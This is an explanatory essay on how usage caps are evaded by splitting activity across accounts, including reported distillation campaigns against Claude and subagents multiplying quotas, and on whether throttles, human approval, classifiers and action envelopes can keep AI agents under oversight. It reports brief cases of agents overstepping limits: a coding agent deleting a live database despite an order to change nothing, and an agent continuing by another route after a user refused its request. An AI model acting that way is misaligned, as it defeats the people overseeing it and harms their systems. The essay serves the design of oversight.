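US banks have dealt with splitting for decades. A bank must file a report with the government when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The report doesn't block the transaction, but it gives people with something to hide a reason to stay below the threshold. They could split $27,000 into three deposits of $9,000, for example.

Under US regulations, a bank must treat several cash deposits as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. If one person deposits $9,000 at each of three branches on a Monday, the deposits count as a single deposit of $27,000. The same applies if three friends make the deposits for one person and the bank knows about the arrangement.

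This rule misses somebody who deposits $9,000 on each of three days. US law therefore also makes it a crime, called structuring, to break up transactions to avoid the report. The penalty can be five years in prison even if the money is legal. A longer counting period would catch more of these deposits automatically, but would also produce many more reports about ordinary businesses.

Structuring depends on a person's purpose, which is hard to tell from the deposits alone. A restaurant that takes $9,000 in cash every day makes the same deposits as a criminal who is avoiding the report. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Some of those depositors may well have split their deposits deliberately, but they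 were not the drug dealers and money launderers Congress had in mind. In 2019 Congress restricted the IRS's power to seize money for structuring alone.

### What Douceur proved about fake identities

A bank can add up a customer's deposits because it has checked who the customer is. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by Microsoft researcher John Douceur, examines what happens when nobody checks identities. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

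Douceur considered a network in which computers can identify one another only through messages and no trusted authority issues identities. A computer can test a newcomer directly or accept one that existing members vouch for.

A direct test uses something the newcomer has only a limited amount of, such as computing power. For example, every newcomer might have to solve a puzzle within a second. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest legitimate machine, so an attacker with more power can solve several at once:

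identities that pass at the same time = attacker's resources / resources of the weakest legitimate member, rounded down

If the network admits old phones and tests everyone at the same time, a server 10,000 times as powerful as one of those phones can pose as 10,000 of them. If it tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can create any number of identities by reusing the server for one after another.

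Vouching does not solve the problem. If a newcomer needs recommendations from five members, an attacker who controls five accepted identities can use them to recommend any number of others.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Preventing them would require all members to have roughly equal resources and to coordinate to test every identity at the same time. This doesn't mean that an attack is easy or worthwhile, and a network could still deter most attackers by requiring enough resources for each identity.

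An AI company that sells access to its models is a central authority, so Douceur's result doesn't apply to it directly. It could in principle refuse to give a customer a second account. But if it opens accounts for anybody with an email address and a payment card, it has little idea how many different customers hold them.

### Thousands of accounts on Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies were allegedly using Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions,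 but Anthropic says this use of Claude broke its terms of service.

The companies used so many accounts partly because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. They went through proxy services, which resell access using large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic also found that DeepSeek had synchronised its traffic across accounts, apparently to get more work done as well as to avoid detection. This suggests that the limits on each account were another reason for using many of them.

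The reported scale has since grown. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, describes a letter to US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges made through nearly 25,000 accounts between April and June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the higher figure could reflect growth in the campaign, better detection or both.

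The September figures make it possible to estimate how active each account was.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

An average of 860 exchanges a day is one every 100 seconds around the clock, which is a lot for a person but plausible for a coding agent. The other two averages would be normal for someone using a chatbot at work. Some accounts were probably much busier than others, but a per-account cap would have been a poor way to stop any of these campaigns. To cut Alibaba's peak by 99%, Anthropic would have had to limit every account to about nine exchanges a day.

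The accused companies have said little. None of the first three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February allegations. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. They quote Tian Feng, who sees the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and notes that distillation is common across the industry. Tian is a former head of research at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic's September report also accuses.

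China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected US officials' accusation that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3, according to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Independent researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the claim, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

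Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for export controls on chips to China, so it has an interest in the accusations. It says it identified the companies from network addresses and data attached to their requests, and in some cases from what other firms had seen. A joint advisory on distillation from three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) makes similar accusations against six companies. Critics mostly dispute how much distillation contributed to Chinese models and whether it is wrong. They largely don't dispute that the account networks existed, which is the claim relevant to caps.

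### Comparing accounts with one another

To detect splitting, a provider has to compare accounts instead of checking each against its own limit. Anthropic looks for signs of coordination, such as shared payment methods, matching timing and large numbers of very similar requests. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for help with data analysis from hundreds of accounts are unlikely to be a coincidence, even though a single such request is harmless.

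Pooling accounts also gives the provider evidence that no single account contains. If a monitor needs 8,000 actions to recognise a fault and an actor spreads 8,000 actions evenly over 1,000 accounts, each account supplies only eight. Once the provider knows that the accounts belong together, it can combine their actions to reach 8,000.

Closing accounts one at a time achieves little if the actor has others. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so it can close them together.

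### Subagents that each have a quota

An AI agent can exceed a cap in this way without anyone intending to evade it. Lazer and colleagues describe a common design in which a coordinating agent divides a job among specialised agents that work in parallel. If the system gives each agent its own quota of 300 requests a minute, a coordinator with 20 subagents can use

(1 + 20) × 300 = 6,300 requests a minute

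If each subagent starts 20 more, there are 421 agents and their combined limit is 126,300. The coordinator is only trying to finish sooner, and it may label every subagent openly. Monitoring for fake accounts would therefore not flag the subagents, and a rule against splitting activity to evade a limit, like the crime of structuring, would not apply.

Each agent may also need to do very little. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents averaged about 25 recorded actions each over four and a half days. Any per-agent cap low enough to constrain them would also have stopped most useful agents.

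The simplest solution is for subagents to draw on the coordinator's quota instead of each receiving a new one. A coordinator with 300 requests a minute could keep 100 and give ten to each of 20 subagents, and the total would stay at 300 regardless of how many levels of delegation were added. Fixed shares waste capacity, though, when one subagent is busy and the others are idle. A shared pool avoids that, but a subagent stuck in a loop could use up the allowance of all the others.

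### Adding up by owner

The same idea applies to accounts. The table compares three remedies with an ordinary per-account cap, using an invented service with 1,000 accounts. One actor holds 200 of them, and 800 ordinary customers hold one each. Everybody wants to send as many requests as possible.

| Rule | Actor with 200 accounts, per minute | Ordinary customer, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests per account | 20,000 | 100 |
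| 100 requests per owner | 100 | 100 |
| 50,000 requests for the whole service, shared equally among accounts | 10,000 | 50 |
| 100 requests per account, at one cent each | 20,000, for $200 | 100, for $1 |

A cap on each owner's total works best here, but the service has to know who owns what. Under a US rule that the SEC adopted in 2011, for example, anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million of shares in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, must register as a large trader. The trader receives an identification number and gives it to each of its brokers, so the SEC can collect the trades and add them up. The rule counts accounts that the trader controls through other companies and forbids splitting up accounts to avoid registering.

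The large-trader rule identifies traders but does not limit them. The CFTC, by contrast, caps how many futures contracts a trader may hold in certain commodities. It generally adds together all positions that a trader controls or owns at least 10% of, and applies the cap to the total.

These rules work largely because brokers already check their customers' identities, and because a trading firm has money and a licence to lose. A provider of AI models would have to start collecting much of the same information. It would also have to decide what counts as one owner. A university with 5,000 researchers might share a network and a payment account, and one person's quota would be too small for it. In the proxy networks, accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Treating such a network as one owner would cap its use effectively, but would wrongly attribute several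 companies' requests to a single owner.

Adding up an owner's activity within one provider also doesn't enforce a cap if the owner can use several providers. If five providers each cap an owner at k, the owner can use 5k in total. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the accused companies deliberately spread their activity across providers, and recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers combine what they see. This would require competitors to share information about their customers.

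### Verified identities for agents

Verified identities could make it easier to add up the activity of an agent's owner. Before using a service, an agent would present a digital credential, signed by an authority, that named the person or company responsible for it. If a subagent's credential also named the agent that started it, the service could count a coordinator and its subagents together.

A credential shows which identity made a request, but not whether the same person has other identities. The issuer therefore has to make sure that nobody gets more than their share of credentials, and a careless issuer could undermine the caps of every service that accepts its credentials.

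Theft is another weakness. Anthropic reports that proxy services open accounts with stolen payment cards and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. A stolen credential would pass the check, and its use would count against the victim's allowance. That allowance would at least cap the activity, and the victim might notice when their own requests stopped working.

Identity checks can also be selective. Anthropic may ask customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of access, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. Most customers never have to show a document, but the checks may also miss an actor whose accounts all look ordinary.

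### A cap on the whole system

A limit on total activity does not depend on identities. If a database can safely handle 50,000 requests a minute, the operator can refuse any beyond that, whoever sends them, so the number of accounts makes no difference to the load on the database.

Splitting does affect who gets through. In the table, the actor with 200 accounts takes a fifth of the total and cuts every ordinary customer's allowance from about 62 requests a minute to 50. With 2,000 accounts, it would take more than 70%, leaving each ordinary customer about 18 requests a minute. An attacker might even use up the shared allowance on purpose to shut other people out. A system-wide cap is therefore suited to limiting harm that depends on the total, such as overloading a database, but it needs another rule to divide the allowance fairly.

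### A puzzle before each visit

If every request has a cost, splitting 1,000 of them across 100 accounts saves nothing. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested a way to impose such a cost on AI agents that browse the web. Before an agent can use a website, it has to solve word puzzles that make its language model generate a lot of text, which takes time and costs money.

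Websites already use tests called CAPTCHAs to tell people from programs, but AI models can now solve many of them. Another method makes the visitor's computer do a long calculation, but this is easy for anyone with the right hardware. Kumar and colleagues wanted a puzzle that takes little computation to create and check, takes a language model a lot of computation to solve, and is hard to pass on to a search engine or a low-paid worker.

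Each of their puzzles hides a word. The agent gets one clue for each letter, and the first letters of the answers spell the word. In one easy puzzle, the answers are Iliad (the ancient epic about Troy), stratification (the layering of social classes), line (a straight path in geometry), ethnography (the immersive research method of anthropologists) and sociology (the study of society), so the word is "isles". Harder puzzles have longer words and more obscure clues. The website prepares the puzzles in advance, so it only has to compare the agent's answer with a stored one.

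On the hardest puzzles, DeepSeek R1 used the most tokens, about 46,000 to reach a correct answer, while the model that wrote the puzzles used about 4,900 per puzzle. Kumar and colleagues put the ratio at 9.2. The average ratio was 6.4 for models that reason at length before answering and 5.2 for other models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need fewer tokens.

The ratio shows that the website spends less than its visitors do, but whether the puzzles deter anyone depends on how the cost of solving them compares with the value of getting in. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, reasoning models used about 4,400 tokens each, or 4.4 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. With one puzzle per page, an agent that opened 20 pages for its user would spend 88 cents. A company copying a million pages would spend $44,000, which might be enough to deter it from copying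 a recipe site.

Requiring a puzzle for each request would probably not have stopped the distillation campaigns. At roughly four cents per puzzle, the 16 million exchanges reported in February would have cost about $700,000 more. By comparison, DeepSeek has quoted $5.6 million for training one of its models, a figure that NSA, CISA and FBI consider misleadingly low. Access to Claude already cost money, and the companies evidently thought its outputs were worth more. The three agencies also say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Under a flat subscription, an extra request costs nothing until the account reaches its cap, so splitting requests across accounts becomes attractive again.

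Kumar and colleagues also tried their puzzles on a live website. Two agents passed in all ten attempts, taking about two and a half minutes with one model and just under five with the other. They needed 30 seconds or less when they used a direct connection for agents. Ten people attempted the puzzles without AI help. Two succeeded without internet access and six with it, after about 11 minutes on average. The puzzles delayed people far more than the agents they were meant to slow down, which is useful against paid human solvers but makes the puzzles unsuitable for a site's ordinary visitors.

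Charging money would be simpler and would not waste electricity on puzzles. But it would need a payment system that lets agents pay very small amounts, and people would have to be willing to pay for pages they now read for free.

### Privacy and access

Linking accounts to their owners creates a record of who uses which services and how much, which a government could demand or a thief could steal. People with good reasons to keep two accounts apart, such as a journalist researching a sensitive subject, could no longer do so. Looking for coordinated accounts can also expose the data of people who have done nothing wrong. Some of the exchanges that Anthropic traced contained names, email addresses and company data sent by users of Chinese models who apparently did not know that their requests were going to Claude.

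One response is to require identification only above a high level of use. The large-trader rule does this, since it applies only to traders who reach its thresholds, but this works only because brokers already know who their smaller customers are. Where small accounts are anonymous, an actor can avoid identification by splitting activity across many accounts and keeping each one below the threshold.

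Cryptography may offer a better answer. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer check each person once and give them a single credential. The holder could prove to a website that they are a real person with only one account there, without revealing their name. Websites could not use the credential to link the person's accounts on different services. This would allow a cap per person without a central record of activity. People could still sell or lend their credentials, and someone with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts on any website that accepted all three.

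Any scheme based on official documents excludes people who have none, a group the World Bank has estimated at roughly 850 million. A service could give unverified users a small allowance instead of turning them away. The allowance would have to be worth less than it costs to create another unverified account, or users could again profit from splitting their activity.

Puzzles and fees protect privacy better, because a service doesn't need to know who is solving or paying. But they are hardest on those with the fewest resources. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, two small models that are cheap to run solved only 4% and 7% of the puzzles, so an agent built on one of them would rarely get in. Kumar and colleagues suggest giving weaker agents easier puzzles and letting people who verify their identity skip the puzzles. But easier puzzles would also take a powerful agent less work, and fake accounts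 that pass the identity check could skip the puzzles too.

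## Whether throttles could replace human pace for AI agents

Even a cap that nobody evades limits only how much an agent does. When people did the work, their slowness came with other protections.

### Ten clerks and one throttled agent

Suppose a company's ten clerks each pay 12 supplier invoices an hour. The company replaces them with an AI agent that could pay 10,000 an hour, but throttles it to 120, the clerks' combined rate.

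| What human pace supplied | Ten clerks | One agent throttled to 120 payments an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A bound on speed | 120 payments an hour | The same |
| Occasions to notice trouble | A clerk looks at every invoice | Somebody has to have the job of looking |
| Understanding of the work | Each clerk knows some of the suppliers | Records, if anyone reads them |
| People able to refuse | Ten | Whoever supervises the agent |
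| Errors that differ | Clerks make partly different mistakes | The agent may repeat one mistake on every similar invoice |
| A limit no setting can raise | More payments require more clerks | An administrator can change the number in seconds |

A throttle fully replaces only the limit that human pace puts on speed. It also leaves time for somebody to notice trouble, which helps if detection runs on a schedule, such as when an accountant checks the bank statement every evening. But a clerk paying an invoice might notice that the supplier's bank details have changed since last month. When an agent pays the invoice, the company will notice the change only if it assigns a person or a program to check.

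People learn how a job works by doing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of these, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. About half sometimes worked without an agent because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A throttle gives people more time to study an agent's work, but they still have to make the effort.

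The number of people involved matters most when the instructions themselves are wrong. Suppose a manager orders a series of fraudulent payments that needs all ten clerks, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The probability that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

AI models can refuse too, but ten copies of one model given the same instructions will tend to make the same decision, so the probability could stay close to 10%.

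The same problem affects checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* expresses the share of cases in which an error gets past a checker as

errors that get through = worker's error rate × checker's miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the worker and the checker fail on the same cases. If the worker gets 10% of cases wrong and the checker independently misses 10% of errors, 1% of cases end in an undetected error. If both fail on the same difficult 10% of cases, the checker misses every error and 10% of cases end in an undetected error.

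People do not fail independently either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which 27 programs written separately by people failed on the same inputs far more often than by chance. Researchers repeated it with 48 programs written by coding agents and again found many shared failures, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. A company can therefore recover some variety by using different models, but not by slowing one model down.

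Human pace was also hard to change. To double its payments, the company would have to hire and train ten more clerks, or tell the existing ones to stop checking bank details, which they might resist. Software limits are easier to change. Citigroup's traders, for example, repeatedly changed a maximum order value without approval.

### How carefully people approve agents' actions

Many companies try to keep people involved by requiring a person's approval before an agent acts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, still required approval by default for every file change and command when the company introduced an alternative in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

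Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would do the same if 97% of the requests were safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

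The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But this was equally true throughout a session, so it does not explain why they became less careful as the session went on. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic replacement for these requests.

Independent evidence supports this. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help, since developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers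 adjusted for how much they used agents.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues could not measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, some of the extra approvals were justified.

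Some approval requests give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

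These findings count against human approval more than against human work. A clerk has to read the name and amount on an invoice to pay it, but an approver can approve the payment without reading them. Adding an approval step to a fast agent therefore does not restore the attention that came with doing the job.

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop.

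### The action envelope

If people approve individual actions badly, they may do better by deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking. This is the purpose of the action envelope in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Whether an action belongs inside depends on five properties:

- how much harm it would do if it were wrong
- whether anyone could undo it, and how quickly
- whether there is time for a competent person to review it
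- whether a check exists that does not depend on the same model
- whether an attacker could influence the information behind it

Reversibility matters most, because it "converts an error into a cost". For example, a security program may block a suspicious network address on its own if the block expires automatically. It may disconnect a live server only if someone has tested how to restore it. In the payments example, the envelope might allow payments of up to $5,000 to known suppliers, held until the next morning so that staff could cancel them. Payments to new bank details would wait for a person to approve them.

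With an envelope, people make fewer and larger decisions, which they may take more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. People can also set an envelope when they are not in a hurry, and the software enforcing it does not get tired. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

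Limits on an AI agent are reliable only if something other than the agent enforces them. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build products around AI agents. One worried that an agent could break the rules in its written instructions, "so the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints." *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit order to change nothing. The company that ran the platform responded by separating development from live data, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

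Refusing an agent's request may not stop it either. A user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests and saw the agent continue by another route, but didn't know whether it still respected the boundary. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nested limits partly for this reason. An agent might work in an isolated area of the computer with restricted network access and caps on requests and spending, so that an action that gets past one limit meets another.

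### Fifty checks an hour

An envelope still leaves the company to decide how much of the agent's work people should check. Suppose its reviewers can carefully check 50 actions an hour. Then

share of actions unchecked = 1 − 50 / actions per hour

If a company's reviewers can check 50 agent actions an hour, a throttle set at that rate lets them check everything. That restores human pace, but the company loses most of the speed it wanted from the agent. At 500 actions an hour, 90% go unchecked, and at 5,000, 99% do. Checking all 5,000 would take 100 times as many reviewers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work without people.

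Every throttle setting involves this trade-off. Reviewers can seem to avoid it by reading less, but one person who approved 5,000 actions in an hour would spend 0.72 seconds on each. Human supervision already seems to decrease as work becomes more complex. Anthropic estimates that people had some involvement in 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

### Sampling

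Reviewers could instead check a random 50 of the 5,000 actions, much as physicians in Utah's acne pilot will eventually review a 10% sample of cases. This works for faults that recur. If 2% of the agent's actions are wrong, the probability that an hour's sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

After two hours it is 87%. But if only one of the 5,000 actions is wrong, the sample has a 1% chance of including it, and the agent has already carried it out.

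*Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts, as an untested hypothesis, that when there are many actions, auditing a sample within a well-designed envelope will catch more errors than approving each action. If errors are isolated, a random 1% sample can catch at most 1% of them, while even the tired testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 5% of dangerous commands, though they handled far fewer than 5,000 requests an hour. Sampling is more promising if errors repeat, or if reviewers choose the riskiest actions instead of sampling at random.

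### Automated review

Automated review can cover every action. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a separate AI check that blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic tested it on the same dangerous commands as the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and its performance did not decline over long sessions. If ten of the 5,000 actions in an hour were dangerous, about one would get through.

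A human check on top of the classifier would have added little. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, which suggests that some commands looked harmless to both. A second check is most useful when it uses different information from the first. Examples include review by a person who knows the project and a fixed rule against deleting live data.

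Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

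Auto mode also has a circuit breaker. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user sees these requests mainly when something unusual is happening, which may make them more attentive. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

### Saving human checks for irreversible actions

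Reversibility offers the best way to divide the work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 5,000 actions an hour, that is

5,000 × 0.008 = 40 irreversible actions an hour

Reviewers who can check 50 actions could approve all 40 irreversible ones in advance and use the other ten checks on a random sample of the rest. The agent would run 100 times as fast as it would with full review.

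The calculation depends on recognising irreversible actions. An automatic sorter that identified them as reliably as the classifier identified dangerous commands would miss more than four an hour and let them through. The 0.8% figure comes from an AI model that judged each action in isolation, and about half of the sample was software work, which is often easy to undo. An agent that mostly wrote to customers would take a much higher share of irreversible actions. An action that is reversible in principle also becomes permanent if nobody notices the mistake in time.

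### Why limits may not hold

A throttle that works as designed still leaves decisions to people, such as whether to stop a run after an alert. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff chose not to stop one. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that attempts to stop an agent or reverse its actions may also fail. They also point out a gap in the EU's AI Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight but places only minimal obligations on the organisations using them to put the oversight measures into practice.

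Commercial pressure can lead developers to loosen a limit long before it is needed. The developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were hesitant about safeguards that made a product less valuable or conflicted with deadlines. Many of the safeguards they did use restricted the autonomy that customers wanted from an agent. A throttle has this problem too, because people can see it slowing the agent every day but can't see the accidents it prevents.

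Users loosen limits as well. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans less than five months later, on 14 August. Anthropic has evidence that auto mode is safer than the requests it replaced, and auto mode ignores the broadest rules that users had written for themselves. But Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code submissions, so it had a commercial reason to make the change whatever the effect on safety.

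A limit can also loosen without anyone changing it, because each task an agent completes may achieve more. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

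A cap of 50 tasks a day would therefore have allowed tasks worth about 50 hours of skilled work in early 2025 and up to 1,350 hours by November 2026. To keep the amount of work constant, the company would have to lower the cap as the horizon grows:

new cap = old cap / 2^(months / 3.6)

After a year, a cap of 50 tasks would have to fall to five. These figures are rough because the tasks are self-contained and the times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are those of skilled people new to a project. Somebody who already knew the project would often need less time. A cap on individual actions would hold up better than a cap on tasks, since longer tasks usually take more steps. But one action can do more if the agent writes and runs a program, as the agent that deleted 48,218 files did.

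Longer tasks also reduce the number of tasks reviewers can check. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, a one-hour task takes six minutes to check and a 27-hour task takes 2.7 hours. A reviewer who used to check ten tasks an hour would check about three in an eight-hour day.

### Keeping people as the ones who act

For some decisions, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* rejects both the envelope and the approval step and argues that people should remain in charge of the action itself. This applies when no independent check exists and either a mistake would be serious or an attacker could have shaped the evidence. The AI then provides information for a person to use in deciding. The paper's example is strange behaviour in an industrial control system, where an attacker may have influenced what the AI model has learned to treat as normal.

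It also reserves several decisions for people in every case, including changing the system's purpose, changing the envelope and switching off a safeguard. It gives three reasons, which hold even if people make no fewer mistakes than the system. First, a system can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing, and only the people it serves are entitled to say what it should do. Second, people take more care over decisions they expect to have to justify. Third, an attacker who has compromised a model has also compromised every check that relies on that model, so the power to stop the system has to lie outside it.

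This defence of human work is narrow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that none of these responsibilities requires a person to approve individual actions, and it favours more autonomy wherever actions are reversible and independently checked. Many developers seem to draw a similar line. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing software, but only 34% did in planning it.

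The argument for keeping people in routine work is that they need the practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed four decades ago that the more reliable automation becomes, the less practice people get for the rare, difficult moments when they have to take over. It recommends scheduling regular work without the machine. The company in the payments example could keep one of its ten clerks to pay a random tenth of the invoices, 12 an hour, by hand. The clerk would stay familiar with the suppliers, and the company could compare the clerk's results with the agent's.
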